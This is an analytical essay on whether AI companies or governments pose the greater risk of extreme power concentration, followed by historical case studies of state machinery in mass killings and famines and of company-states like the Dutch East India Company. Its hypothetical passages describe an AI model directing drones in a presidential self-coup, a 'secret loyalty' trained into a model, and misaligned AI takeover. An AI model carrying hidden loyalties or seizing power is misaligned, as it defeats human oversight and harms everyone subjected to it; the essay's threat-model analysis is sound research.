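# Whether AI developers or governments are the main source of power concentration from advanced AI

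## What it means to be the main source of power concentration

Extreme power concentration means that a very small group of people makes the decisions that matter for everyone, and nobody else can remove or check that group. Advanced AI could bring it about, in one country or across the world, and people who study the danger disagree about whether it comes mainly from the companies that build AI or from governments. Hadshar writes in *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration* that, among those who fear a deliberate seizure of power, some mostly picture the chief executive of an AI company taking over the world, while others mostly picture a head of state doing so.

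In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026) attributes most of the danger to routes that involve a head of government, mainly because a company that wanted to rule would first have to get past its own government. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, the AI-risk researcher Cotra (2026) worries that a company with a lead of a few months at the right moment could pull so far ahead that the army and the police would depend on it. This dispute is partly about facts, but it also arises because "main source" can mean at least five things, and a single event can have a different main source under each.

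### Power, the state and the developer

The usual starting point is the definition by the German sociologist Max Weber. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, Weber (1922) defined power as the probability that one actor in a social relationship can "carry out his own will despite resistance", whatever that probability rests on. We can therefore use his definition to compare a company with a government on the same scale, even though a chief executive's power rests on money, data centres and staff and a general's rests on soldiers.

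In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs adapted this for AI, defining power as the ability of an actor to secure the outcomes it favours, including over the resistance of others. The word "including" makes it explicit that an actor can have power without facing resistance, for example by shaping what people know and believe so that opposition never forms. They list this control over knowledge alongside economic, political and military power.

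In the lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, Weber also gave the standard definition of the state as a community that successfully claims a "monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" over a territory. In practice that means a lasting organisation with an army, police, courts, tax offices and records. The government is the people who direct this organisation at a given time, including the head of government. State machinery is the officials, forces, registers, transport and legal orders through which a government carries out its decisions. An election can change the government while the tax office keeps the same clerks and files. The people who make up the machinery can also refuse to carry out the government's decisions, as when soldiers stay in their barracks despite a president's order.

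A developer is a company that trains the most capable AI systems, together with the people who direct it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are examples. The definition excludes chip makers and cloud firms, though developers could not work without them. Segal observes in *The AI Balance of Power* that developers have most of the ability to build new models and most of the knowledge of those models' strengths and weaknesses, so states need them as partners.

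### How extreme is extreme?

Stead and Hobbs set three conditions. AI has to enable one actor or a small group to acquire power, that actor or group has to use it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the new order has to become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

Ordinary market dominance does not come close to meeting all three. According to Stead and Hobbs, Nvidia had 83% of the market for AI chips by value in the first quarter of 2026, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Shares like these could help someone acquire power, but Nvidia's customers can still vote, sue, lobby for regulation, and buy from a good rival if one emerges. Similarly, a president who can issue decrees and command the army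 alone is merely a strong executive if courts can overrule the decrees and voters can vote the president out.

Existing dictatorships are harder to classify. They disempower most of their people, which Stead and Hobbs already count as a severe harm. But dictatorships have lacked permanence, because generals and security chiefs can depose the ruler, rival states can win a war, and the ruler eventually dies. The worry is that AI could weaken all of these limits. Even death might not end a ruler's control if a government run by AI systems kept pursuing the ruler's aims.

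Writers have not agreed on how few rulers make a concentration of power extreme. nonplus uses fewer than 25 people. Hadshar notes that others also worry about hundreds or thousands of people with unchecked power. A group that size could easily include officials, executives and investors, which would make it harder to tell whether companies or governments were responsible. Territory also matters, because no single government makes all the important decisions in the world today. A coup in one country would therefore be only a step towards world control, though perhaps a large one. Davidson, Finnveden and rosehadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, think that someone seeking world control might do best to start by taking over the United States, or whichever country leads in AI.

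### Why AI might concentrate power

Power today is very uneven but still spread out. *Extreme power concentration*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that no country earns more than a quarter of world output and no company earns as much as 1%. The United States earns about a quarter, while Walmart, the company with the largest revenue, takes in $680 billion in a world economy of $110 trillion, or about 0.6%. If anything, this overstates Walmart's share, since revenue includes what the company pays its suppliers, while world output counts only the value added at each stage. On the other hand, a government can spend only part of its country's output. Even so, US output is about forty times Walmart's revenue, and this comparison leaves out military power.

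80,000 Hours gives two main reasons why AI could upset this. The first is that AI replaces human labour. Large undertakings have always needed a lot of people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon employs 1.5 million. Whoever is in charge has to pay those people and persuade them that the work is at least acceptable. A small group with a workforce of AI systems could carry out such projects without having to persuade workers. Income would also move from workers to the owners of capital. About half of world output, roughly $50 trillion a year, currently pays for human labour. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and states have stayed in line with people's interests only because they needed people to take part. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* points out that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers.

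The second reason is that AI may give one project a very large lead. If AI systems do the research that improves AI systems, progress could become extremely fast, which is known as an intelligence explosion. The leading companies are now within a few months of one another, but, as Cotra explains, the same gap in time becomes a much larger gap in capability when progress speeds up. For example, if capability on some measure doubles every year, a three-month lead makes the leader about 1.2 times as capable as its closest rival, compared with eight times as capable if it doubles every month.

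These mechanisms do not obviously favour the same actor. A sudden lead would at first benefit the developer that has it. Replacing labour helps anyone who runs a large organisation and wants to stop depending on its members, including heads of government, who command armed forces. Ordinary people could lose their leverage this way even if a dozen developers were equally good. So whether someone sees developers or governments as the greater danger will depend partly on which mechanism they expect to be stronger.

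Either mechanism could also turn out to be weak. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that an intelligence explosion might never start, or might stop early enough for those who are behind to catch up, and that commercial competition might keep strong models widely distributed.

### Five meanings of "main source"

Someone who calls developers or governments the main source of the danger could be answering any of these questions:

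- Who supplies the capability? The answer is nearly always a developer, because developers train the models.
- Who starts the seizure? This is a question about intentions, and sometimes it has no answer, since power can also drift to a few people through economic forces that nobody set in motion for that purpose.
- Whose instruments carry it out? Instruments here means weapons, police, courts, payment systems, data centres, and the legal authority to use them.
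- Who ends up in control?
- Where would prevention do most? That is, at which organisation would a given amount of effort reduce the danger furthest?

A hypothetical case shows how far the answers can diverge. A president is about to leave office under a constitutional term limit. The army has replaced most of its infantry with armed drones, and a model from the country's leading developer directs them. The president's appointees in the defence ministry configure the model to put the president's commands first. (Forethought thinks a powerful head of state could push for this despite nominal legal constraints.) On the last day of the term, the drones surround the legislature and the supreme court. Several generals object, but this makes no difference because they have no troops to withhold. This is a self-coup, in which a leader who holds office lawfully seizes unlawful power.

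The company supplied the capability, but the president started the seizure and ended up in control. The state held most of the instruments, namely the drones, the chain of command and the budget that paid for them. Still, if the model ran in the company's data centres and the company could have switched it off, the company held one too.

Prevention is less straightforward, because either the legislature or the developer could have acted. The legislature could have forbidden the army to field drones that obey only one person, or the developer could have trained the model to refuse unlawful orders. Cotra proposes that governments require developers to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. Such a model should refuse unlawful orders from a president as well as from a chief executive. It is therefore consistent to believe that governments are the main danger and that developers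 are the best place to intervene. However, 80,000 Hours warns that more government oversight of AI companies might make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for government officials to do so.

The case changes if, before the sale, the developer's chief executive had given the model a secret loyalty (a hidden disposition, trained into an AI system, to serve someone other than its apparent masters). The president gives the same orders and the drones surround the same buildings, but the next morning they answer to the chief executive. The instruments are still mostly the state's, but control has passed to the developer. It is also no longer clear who started the seizure, because the president and the chief executive each had a plot.

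The weight the supplier deserves depends on how easily the president could have found another. If five developers sell comparable models, one refusal achieves little, but if only one model is good enough for the job, its developer can end the plot by refusing and so has a lot of bargaining power. Full nationalisation would make the supplier part of the state. Linch, a reader commenting on Cotra's essay, thinks partial or full nationalisation of AI companies is much more likely than a company overpowering the state.

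Published claims often mix several of these meanings. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei ranks the actors who might misuse AI to seize power: the Chinese Communist Party first, then democracies that are competitive in AI, then other non-democratic countries with large data centres, and finally AI companies. Amodei runs Anthropic, and admits that it is awkward for the chief executive of an AI company to judge this. The ranking is based on access to AI, existing political power, and a history of repression. On access alone, developers would come near the top. They come last because of the instruments of power they lack, which in Amodei's view are mainly "the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state".

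Other writers give a state-centred account, which treats the state as a possible cause of catastrophe as well as a regulator. Mises Wire's *The Threats of AI Come from the State*, from a libertarian institute, calls the state the "bad actor" with the worst record of all. This is mostly a claim about who has started and carried out past harms, but the article also makes a claim about supply, because US government agencies funded the early research behind neural networks, the technology today's models run on. This is a very loose sense of supply, since paying for research decades ago gives a government no control over a model that a company trains now.

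*Governments pose larger risks than corporations* makes a different argument, that the most powerful human organisations pose the largest risks and that the governments of the United States and China are much more powerful than any company. The post concedes that companies might have behaved in the same way had they been the most powerful organisations, and that some might keep nuclear arsenals if governments let them. If the danger comes mainly from being the most powerful organisation rather than from being a state, then a developer that became more powerful than its government would pose the same danger.

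### When AI systems take power for themselves

Suppose, finally, that the drones surround the legislature and then obey nobody. That would be an AI takeover, not power concentration among humans. Davidson and colleagues compare an AI takeover with an AI-enabled coup. Both begin when humanity develops superhuman AI and end when that AI seizes power. In a takeover, the AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend, and it seizes power for itself, whereas in a coup it seizes power for a small group that controls it. Kulveit and colleagues mainly discuss a slower route, in which people in general lose influence as AI replaces them in one role after another, without anyone seizing power.

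80,000 Hours expects many scenarios to involve some of both power concentration among humans and AI takeover, but distinguishes the two because some humans still hold power even in the extreme case of power concentration. nonplus separates them by giving estimates only for a world in which AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend.

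## How mass killing and man-made famine relied on the state

Mises Wire's charge that the state has the worst record of all rests largely on the twentieth century, when governments killed or starved tens of millions of people outside combat. A stronger claim often made alongside it is that nobody could have done harm on that scale without a state. Killing or starving millions takes lists, police, transport and officials in every district, and only states had all of these. If that is right and still holds, a developer that wanted to rule by force would have to capture a state or build an equivalent, whereas a head of government already has one.

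Comparing neighboring places where state machinery was stronger or weaker, and examining places where it had collapsed, helps show whether mass killing and man-made famine relied on the state. A list of atrocities cannot settle this, because states ran most large undertakings in the twentieth century, good and bad, and would appear in nearly every atrocity even if their machinery made little difference.

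### Despotic power, infrastructural power and legibility

In 1984 the sociologist Michael Mann distinguished two kinds of state power. Despotic power is the range of things that rulers can do without routinely negotiating with other groups in society. Infrastructural power, as *Infrastructural Power and the State in the Age of Geoeconomic Competition* (2026) summarises it, is the state's capacity to penetrate civil society and implement policies across its territory. Mann illustrated despotic power with a storybook queen who shouts "off with his head" and gets her way, provided that the man is within reach. In many old empires, the emperor could execute any courtier but had little idea who lived in a distant province or what they harvested. A modern democracy is closer to the reverse, because the prime minister cannot jail a rival but the tax office can take a share of nearly every wage before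 the worker receives it. The regimes of Hitler, Stalin and Mao had a great deal of both kinds.

Governments also need infrastructural power to pay pensions and vaccinate children, and it can even restrain rulers. *Mann, war, and cyberspace* argues that it can be used for despotic ends, especially in wartime, but that it also gives firms and civic groups channels for contesting what the state does.

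In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott traced much of this capacity to the records and standards that states imposed. Villagers may know one another by nicknames and measure a field by how long it takes to plough, but an outsider cannot tax or conscript such a village without a local guide. States therefore imposed permanent surnames, standard measures, land maps and population registers. These made society "legible", meaning that an official in the capital could understand it from records. Scott wrote, in a passage Eliason quotes, that legibility "provides the capacity for large-scale social engineering".

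In the chapter *Authoritarian High Modernism*, Scott argues that state capacity produces disasters when it is combined with an ambition to redesign society along rational lines, the unrestrained use of state power, and a civil society too weak to resist. Understanding Society's *High modernism and expert knowledge* (2010) describes the core of Scott's book as the damage states do when they impose a theory of social change. Scott wrote mainly about schemes meant to improve people's lives. Genocide is a different kind of project, but it also requires officials to find, sort and move people.

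### What the machinery did

The killers first had to identify their victims. Rwandan identity cards recorded whether the holder was Hutu or Tutsi, so men at roadblocks could tell which strangers were Tutsi. The economic historian Gregory, in *The Great Terror*, lists the card files available to the NKVD, the Soviet political police: internal passport records, criminal records, and registers of people who had lost the vote or been expelled from the party.

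Victims also had to lose the protection of the law. The Nuremberg laws of 1935 stripped German Jews of citizenship. A law of November 1941 went further and took citizenship and all remaining property from Jews who lived abroad, including those Germany had deported there. In Hanover, according to Zukunft heißt Erinnern's *State Tax Office*, the city coordinated the evictions, the Gestapo (the Nazi secret police) arranged the removal of belongings, and tax officials sold the property at public auctions.

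Central offices then turned the aim into quotas. The Gestapo told a town how many Jews to deliver to a particular train, Moscow told each region how many people to shoot, and Beijing told each province how much grain to hand over. Police, soldiers and party activists enforced the quotas, and the states used railways and grain depots to move people and grain. Governments also kept the news from spreading. The NKVD hid the times and places of executions and filed the execution papers separately, which made it harder for relatives to learn of a death. The Chinese government limited reports of the famine and blamed the weather and corrupt local officials.

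A militia can do some of this, such as writing a list, manning a roadblock or burning a village, but it would struggle to do all of it at once across a whole country for years.

### The Holocaust

In *The Destruction of the European Jews* (1961), the classic account of the Holocaust as administration, the political scientist Raul Hilberg divided the process into steps. Officials defined who was a Jew, then seized those people's property, concentrated them in particular places, and killed them. No single agency ran the whole process. The civil service, the army, industry and the Nazi party each did a part, and many of the people involved were doing something close to their ordinary jobs. The railway, for example, billed the security police for deportees at passenger fares, with a reduction for children.

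*The Cost of State-Building* (Heldring, 2025) draws on a case study of Leipzig, where the police learned in January 1942 that a deportation transport would pass through. The mayor called in the head of the local police, the heads of the finance and labour offices, and other municipal staff. The city provided a school with a gymnasium as an assembly point. It later used the labour office instead and provided trams to take people there. The Jewish council, a body the Nazis had imposed on the community, had to draw up a list of names. Municipal officials then added people they thought the council had left out and removed those they believed to be dead or unavailable. The housing and finance offices knew where people were because they had already expropriated and rehoused them.

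To test whether the quality of this administration affected how many people died, Heldring compares municipalities within 50 kilometres of Prussia's former border, on either side. Prussia had built unusually capable local government from 1808 onwards, before it unified Germany in 1871, and other German states had reformed less thoroughly. Relative to their Jewish population in 1939, the formerly Prussian municipalities deported 36% more people. The difference also appears between stops of the same train, which rules out explanations based on the route, the guards or the size of the train.

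The evidence is against antisemitism as the explanation for the Prussian difference in deportations. Heldring collected 744 incidents of antisemitic harassment and violence from before the Nazis took power, mostly committed by party thugs rather than officials, and found no difference between formerly Prussian municipalities and others. But the formerly Prussian ones provided more public services and collected more tax, both before and after 1933. The same administrative competence helped them deport people once the government wanted that. The effect was concentrated where the Nazis had won more votes and where district administrators had shown early zeal, so what capable offices did depended on who ran them. This is strong evidence about differences in efficiency within one state, but it doesn't show how many people would have died without any local administration.

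The comparison between countries is better known but harder to interpret. *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival* (Croes, 2006) reports that 27% of the 140,000 Jews in the Netherlands survived the German occupation, compared with 60% of about 66,000 in Belgium and 75% of about 320,000 in France. Antisemitism had been comparatively weak in the Netherlands before the war, yet the death rate there was nearly three times the French rate.

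Population registers are a large part of the usual explanation. In January 1941 the German administration ordered everyone in the Netherlands with at least one Jewish grandparent to register. 160,820 people registered, and hardly anyone is known to have refused. Clerks copied the information onto cards in the municipal registers, and the national inspectorate of registers used the forms to build a card catalogue of Jews, with a copy for the German agency that selected people for deportation. The German security police found this too slow and ordered municipalities to send in their own lists and keep them up to date. *The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001) places such episodes in a wider history of population data systems and human rights abuses. According to Responsible Data's *Dangerous Data*, the Dutch had meant their system to follow people "from cradle to grave", and the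 occupiers adapted it to register Jews and Roma. The Dutch historian Johan Blom, whose work Croes reviews, particularly emphasizes these nearly complete registers and Dutch identity cards, which were hard to forge.

Croes doubts that a national explanation is enough, because survival ranged from 20% in Drenthe to 51% in Utrecht and 56% in Zeeland, where few Jews lived, even though the same registration order applied everywhere. To explain the gaps, Croes points to the security police, who were much better at finding hidden Jews in some districts than in others. The availability of hiding places also mattered. About 25,000 Jews hid in the Netherlands and about 25,000 in Belgium, roughly 18% of the Dutch Jewish population and 38% of the Belgian. Dutch resistance groups capable of hiding people mostly formed after the spring of 1943, when the Germans had already deported most of those who would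 die.

According to *General Introduction Part II* from EHRI, a European network for Holocaust research, French police arrested almost 13,000 Jews in the Paris region in July 1942, using names and addresses from French files. The Germans depended on this help because they had only about 7,400 police in France, while the French had about 100,000. But the French government at Vichy, which collaborated with Germany, had agreed to hand over only foreign and stateless Jews. After protests from church leaders and pressure from the United States, it suspended large-scale arrests in September 1942, and the Germans could not fill any of the thirty trains they had ready for October.

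The Dutch cabinet had fled to London and left its civil servants in place under German supervision. By 1942 the senior SS officer in the country, Hanns Rauter, had reorganised the Dutch police under German control and told the top official at the interior ministry that Jews were no longer the ministry's business. France and the Netherlands both had officials who could find and arrest people, but in France a government with its own political worries still controlled many of them and could tell them to stop.

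### Order 00447

On 30 July 1937 Nikolai Ezhov, the head of the NKVD, signed Order 00447 for a campaign against "former kulaks, active anti-soviet elements, and criminals" (Ezhov 1937, translated in *Mass Repressions*). Kulaks were peasants whom the regime classed as prosperous. The order divided the victims into two categories, one to be shot and the other to be sent to camps or prisons for long terms, and set a number for each category in every region. The Dmitriev Affair's *Yezhov’s initial quotas for 1st and 2nd category arrests, July 1937* lists 47,450 executions in Russia, 8,000 in Ukraine and 10,000 among prisoners already in the camps, within totals of 75,950 executions and 193,000 sentences of imprisonment. The NKVD was supposed to finish in four months, which Gregory calculates required 883 executions and 2,240 prison sentences every working day.

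Ordinary courts could not have kept up, so the order replaced them with troikas, three-person panels headed by an NKVD officer. The accused were not present and could not appeal. Interrogators obtained confessions by torture or false promises, and a confession took the place of evidence. By 1938 some files contained little more than a name, an address, an occupation, one line of accusation and the sentence. On 9 October 1937 the Leningrad troika sentenced 658 people to death.

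The quotas rose because regional officials asked for more. Ezhov's order invited them to petition for increases, and Gregory explains that they feared looking lazy or disloyal if they did not. A Politburo decision, Bukovsky Archives' *31 January 1938, Pb 57/48* (2017), extended the operation in some places and required troikas elsewhere to finish by mid-February. Bukovsky Archives' *1937 to 1952* records that this decision raised the quotas in 22 republics and regions, and that a request for another 1,000 executions came from the Siberian city of Omsk that May. *Regional influences on the formulation and implementation of NKVD Order 00447* (2010) indicates that the regions played a significant but subordinate role, influencing the choice of victims and the size of the quotas in a campaign that Moscow controlled.

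The operation lasted sixteen months. The Dmitriev Affair, summarising the historian Nicolas Werth, reports that 767,000 people were sentenced and that the NKVD shot 387,000 of them, five times the original figure. Gregory gives 681,000 shot under the order. That is almost exactly the total in Soviet records for all political executions in 1937 and 1938, including separate campaigns against Poles, Germans and others, so 387,000 is more likely for Order 00447 alone.

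The Soviet state needed only crude information about its victims. A card showing that someone had once been a kulak was enough, and whether that person had done anything since hardly mattered. But the state did need a chain of offices that could receive a quota from Moscow, kill that many people, and regularly report progress by telegram or post.

### China's famine of 1959 to 1961

The Chinese famine killed more people than any other famine in history. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) reports estimates from 16.5 million to 45 million deaths, nearly all in the countryside. The government's policies caused most of the deaths, although, unlike the NKVD, it had not set out to kill its victims. It began to respond systematically only in the summer of 1960, after a large proportion of the victims had died.

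China's harvest per person fell by about 15% in 1959, and the government then took a larger share than usual for the cities, for export and for its reserves. Meng and colleagues calculate that people in the countryside still had an average of about 2,329 calories a day each, almost three times the 804 they estimate people needed to stay alive. Mass starvation was therefore possible only if some rural areas had far less food than others. Death rates were also higher in the provinces that grew more food per person, which did not happen in other years.

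One explanation for the famine is how the state collected grain. Planners estimated each region's harvest in advance from past harvests and set a quota that would leave peasants roughly the food they needed to work. More productive regions therefore gave up a larger share. The government did not adjust the quotas to the actual harvest, so any shortfall from the estimate came entirely out of the peasants' food.

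A made-up example shows why the best farmland suffered most. Two regions have equal populations, and each needs 80 units of grain. The fertile region normally harvests 200 units, so its quota is 120. The poor region normally harvests 100, so its quota is 20. If both harvests fall by 15%, the fertile region harvests 170, hands over 120 and keeps 50, while the poor region harvests 85, hands over 20 and keeps 65. The fertile region has less to eat even though it grew twice as much.

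Meng and colleagues estimate that this mechanism accounts for 32% to 43% of the deaths. Other causes could account for the rest, such as the zeal of provincial leaders, to which another study they cite attributes about 16%. The state also blocked ways that peasants might have saved themselves. It had abolished private markets and banned private stores of grain, sometimes with campaigns to find hidden food, and it prevented people from leaving. The famine ended when the government sent large amounts of grain back to the countryside in 1961.

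This case complicates the idea that more infrastructural power means more death. The Chinese state was strong enough to take grain from villages nationwide, but Meng and colleagues think it was too weak to find out quickly how bad the harvest was and change its quotas. Political tension also made honest reporting harder. With better information, the same government might have starved far fewer people, assuming it wanted to avoid a famine. Scott's picture of a state that can read society from the capital fits badly here, because the planners' information was out of date.

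### Rwanda in 1994

Rwanda had far less machinery than Germany or the Soviet Union, and much of the killing was done with machetes. Over about a hundred days, soldiers, youth militias and ordinary civilians killed between 500,000 and 1,000,000 Tutsi and moderate Hutu. The political scientist Scott Straus estimated in *The Order of Genocide* (2006) that about three-quarters of the country's Tutsi were killed and that 14% to 17% of adult men took part. Heldring's *The Origins of Violence in Rwanda* (2019) reports those figures and describes how the government prepared. Hardliners in the ruling party and the army had stockpiled machetes and drawn up lists of prominent Tutsi. Within an hour of the president's plane being shot down on 6 April, assassins were killing opposition politicians and roadblocks were going up across the country. Radio broadcasters called on people to kill, and local officials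 organised them.

Straus, who interviewed convicted killers in Rwandan prisons, found that many had acted more out of fear of the advancing rebels and pressure from other Hutu than out of long-standing hatred of Tutsi. Because the hardliners controlled the state, they had the authority to make killing look like official policy and could use local officials to spread it from hill to hill.

Heldring asks whether a longer history of state rule made this mobilisation easier. Rwanda suits the question because its first state, the Nyiginya kingdom, expanded gradually between 1700 and 1897 to roughly the country's present borders, leaving some areas with up to two centuries more of central rule than others. Heldring compares violence across 1,449 small districts according to when the kingdom absorbed them. Because the kingdom might have conquered obedient or prosperous places first, Heldring also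 predicts when it arrived from each district's distance to Nyanza, an early capital from which it spread outwards. Nyanza has little national importance today and, judging by archaeological and soil data, did not stand out before the kingdom began.

An extra century of state rule is associated with eight percentage points more violence during the genocide, roughly a doubling of the 8% average. In the years just before and after the genocide, when governments were fighting rebels and wanted people to stay loyal, it is associated with 37% fewer violent events. This reversal suggests that people in places with longer state rule did more of what the government of the day wanted. If some fixed feature of these places had made them violent, it should have done so in all these years.

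The mechanism in Rwanda differs from the one in Germany. Heldring found no sign that areas with a longer history of state rule have better public services or higher government spending today, but they do seem to have stronger norms of obedience. In an experiment with 420 people near an abandoned eighteenth-century border of the kingdom, those from the side with a century more of state rule were more likely to follow a costly rule that nobody enforced. So the state's reach depended partly on habits that people had learned from their parents.

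Old states may not all leave such habits behind. A similar study of the Kuba kingdom in Congo, which had formal laws and courts, found that descendants of its people were less likely to follow unenforced rules. Heldring suspects that Kuba's formal institutions had replaced social norms, whereas the Nyiginya kingdom had relied on those norms.

### Counting the dead

The best-known attempt to count killings by governments is by the American political scientist R. J. Rummel, who coined the word "democide" for murder by a government. The term covers genocide, massacres, executions and deaths from deliberate starvation or forced labour, but not soldiers' deaths in combat. In *Death by Government* (1994), Rummel put the total for 1900 to 1987 at about 169 million. Four regimes account for about three-quarters of this: the Soviet Union with 62 million, communist China with 35 million, Nazi Germany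 with 21 million and Nationalist China with 10 million. Rummel later raised the total for the whole century to about 262 million, mainly by reclassifying 38 million deaths in the Chinese famine as democide and using a much larger figure for colonial rule.

Rummel reached these numbers by collecting thousands of published estimates rather than by working in archives. For each episode, Rummel set a low, a middle and a high figure, then added them up across episodes. The range was very wide, and Rummel conceded that the first total could be as high as 360 million. Adding more estimates does not make the result reliable if the estimates are bad. For example, if exiles and wartime propagandists exaggerated a death toll, their figures raise the middle figure. The historian Tomislav Dulić checked the numbers for communist Yugoslavia and concluded that unreliable sources and the way Rummel combined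 them had inflated the result.

Of Rummel's estimates, later research has undercut the Soviet one most. He attributed about 43 million deaths to Stalin's rule. In 2011, drawing on two decades of research in the opened archives, the historian Timothy Snyder estimated that Stalin's regime deliberately killed about 6 million civilians, or 9 million including foreseeable deaths from deportation, hunger and the camps. Using Snyder's figures lowers Rummel's total by more than 30 million, though it is still immense.

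Rummel's democide total cannot show whether governments are more dangerous than other actors, because democide is by definition killing by governments. Rummel even counted rebel armies and warlords as quasi-governments when they controlled territory. His total is a rough estimate of how many people governments have killed, but it does not measure how many people other groups killed or how many would have died if the governments had been weaker.

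### Where the state had gone

Snyder also presents the most serious challenge to the idea that strong states make mass killing possible, arguing in *Black Earth* (2015) that Jews were in the greatest danger where a state had been destroyed. The Soviet Union and Germany had between them abolished Poland, Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia. Jews there lost their citizenship, and with it any court, police force or government with a reason to protect them. Snyder contrasts Estonia, where the Germans and their local helpers killed about 99% of the Jews they found, with Denmark, where the state survived under occupation and about 99% of Jewish citizens lived.

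Comparing Estonia with Denmark makes the argument look stronger than it is, because only about a thousand Jews remained in Estonia when the Germans arrived, and Danish Jews could escape across a narrow strait to neutral Sweden. Bulgaria is a better test because the same government treated citizens and non-citizens differently. It was a German ally that kept its own institutions. In 1943 it handed over more than 11,000 Jews from territory it had occupied in Greece and Yugoslavia, to whom it had not given citizenship. After protests at home, it did not deport the roughly 48,000 Jews who were citizens. Vichy France also gave up foreign Jews much more readily than French ones.

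Snyder is right that Hilberg's account of railway timetables and card indexes covers only part of the Holocaust. In the occupied Soviet Union, German units and local auxiliaries shot around two million Jews, often within walking distance of their homes. The killers did not need a national register, because neighbours and local police could identify Jews for them.

But the killers in those places were backed by a state. German police battalions, SS units and the army followed the German state's orders and carried weapons it had bought. Snyder's evidence shows that having a state of one's own is a protection, and that killers need much less administration when nobody protects the victims. It does not show that mass killing can happen without a state. The Netherlands falls in between. Its administration was intact, but its government had gone and could no longer restrain it. That combination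 proved worse for Jews than either the Belgian or the French arrangement, though Croes's regional figures show that other factors also mattered.

The partition of British India in 1947 is harder to reconcile with the view that mass killing requires a state. Hindus, Sikhs and Muslims killed one another, especially in Punjab, and estimates of the dead run from about 200,000 to 2 million. Between 12 and 15 million people fled or moved. No central government ordered the killing. Crowds, armed bands and party militias did much of it, while the police split along religious lines and a boundary force of soldiers failed to keep order. Attackers also stopped refugee trains and killed the passengers.

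State machinery played some part. Many fighters were veterans of the British Indian army, and the historian Ian Copland has shown that the rulers of Alwar and Bharatpur, two semi-independent princely states, used their own troops against Muslims. Still, it would be a stretch to say the killing as a whole depended on them. The violence also had a different outcome from the Rwandan genocide. In much of Punjab it drove a religious minority across a border, and most of those people survived. In Rwanda, where the government wanted nobody to escape and had officials on every hill, about three-quarters of the Tutsi died.

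### What "depended on" can mean

India shows that mass killing can happen without a state, at least up to hundreds of thousands of deaths. It is much more plausible that particular kinds of harm require one. A crowd cannot requisition grain from a whole country according to last year's harvest, or send execution quotas to 65 regions. Leaving aside companies that governed territory, it is hard to find a twentieth-century case in which an organisation without a state's resources deliberately killed millions. The wars in Congo after 1998 may have caused millions of deaths while the state had largely collapsed, but most of those people died of disease and hunger, and the armies of neighbouring states did much of the fighting.

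A weaker reading is that mass killing and man-made famine usually involved a state. Rummel's work supports this even after large corrections, but so would almost any history of the century, since states had most of the soldiers and guns. This gives us little reason to expect the same pattern if someone other than a state acquired comparable means.

The best-supported reading is that state machinery amplified what rulers wanted to do. Heldring's two studies come closest to measuring this, and both find large effects, with 36% more deportations in one and a doubling of violence in the other. The same machinery also improved public services in Prussia and reduced violence in Rwanda when the government wanted peace. China's famine shows that state machinery can also amplify a mistake, particularly when it is better at extracting resources than at reporting back to rulers.

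Twentieth-century history is much better evidence about whose instruments carry out a seizure of power or a mass killing than about who starts one. Governments begin with a large advantage over AI developers because they already have these instruments, but the advantage belongs to whoever controls them, which may not be the government that built them. Dutch officials had designed their registers for peacetime administration, but within a year of the invasion the German occupiers were using them to list the country's Jews, and in July 1942 they began sending the people on those lists to death camps.

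## Large-scale harm by companies, and how far it needed a state

Unlike most twentieth-century companies, some earlier ones had their own soldiers or tax collectors, and a few conquered whole countries. These earlier companies are the best test of the claim that only states do harm on the largest scale, because they had the owners and aims of a business and many of the powers of a government.

Phillips and Sharman (2020), in *Company-states and the creation of the global international system*, use the term "company-states" for chartered trading companies such as the Dutch and English East India Companies. A ruler or parliament gave a group of merchants a charter granting them a monopoly on some trade in some part of the world. The charter usually also let them raise armies, make war and peace with non-European rulers, mint coins, collect taxes and try criminals. Shareholders owned the company,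 and a board of directors ran it for profit. In the seventeenth century, no navy from East Africa east to the Americas was stronger than the Dutch East India Company's (VOC's). The English East India Company eventually ruled about a fifth of the world's population.

Governments gave these powers away because they were too weak to use them overseas. They had little money, and a letter to Asia took months to arrive. The kings of France, Denmark and Portugal tried to raise private money for similar companies while keeping control, but investors mostly stayed away. The French companies were so unattractive that nobles who owed a fine could settle it by buying shares.

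### The Dutch company in the Banda Islands

The charter of the Dutch East India Company (VOC) opens with the Dutch parliament, the States General, attributing the country's prosperity mainly to trade (Reynders and Gerritsen, *A Translation of the Charter of the Dutch East India Company*, 2009). The important clause is article 35, which, according to *The Rise of the Company-State*, gave the VOC sovereign rights, including explicit powers to wage war and conduct diplomacy that the English East India Company's first charter, of 1600, had lacked.

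The company used them in the Banda Islands, now part of eastern Indonesia, which were then the only source of nutmeg. About 15,000 people lived there, with no king, in villages led by wealthy men. The VOC wanted to be the only buyer, but the islanders imported much of their food and wanted to keep trading with Javanese, Malay and English merchants. In 1609 the company began building a fort despite their objections. The islanders lured its admiral into the forest and killed him, and they killed 46 Dutchmen in all. Jan Pieterszoon Coen, who later ran the company's operations in Asia, was there.

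Yuwono and ter Braake describe what followed in *Conquest of the Banda Islands by the Vereenigde Oostindische Compagnie (1609–1621)*. In 1614 the directors decided to conquer all the islands, even if this destroyed the inhabitants and lost the company money. In 1616 company troops took the island of Ay, and 400 people drowned trying to escape. Leaders on other islands then signed a treaty, translated in *Treaties, Trade and Violence*, that forbade them to sell spices to anyone except representatives of the States General, "His Excellency" and the company's directors. But the islanders kept trading with others. In 1621 Coen arrived with 19 ships, 1,655 European soldiers and 286 mercenaries, and overran the largest island, Lontor, in two days. The mercenaries beheaded 24 of its leaders. When people still resisted from the hills, Coen's troops destroyed their villages.

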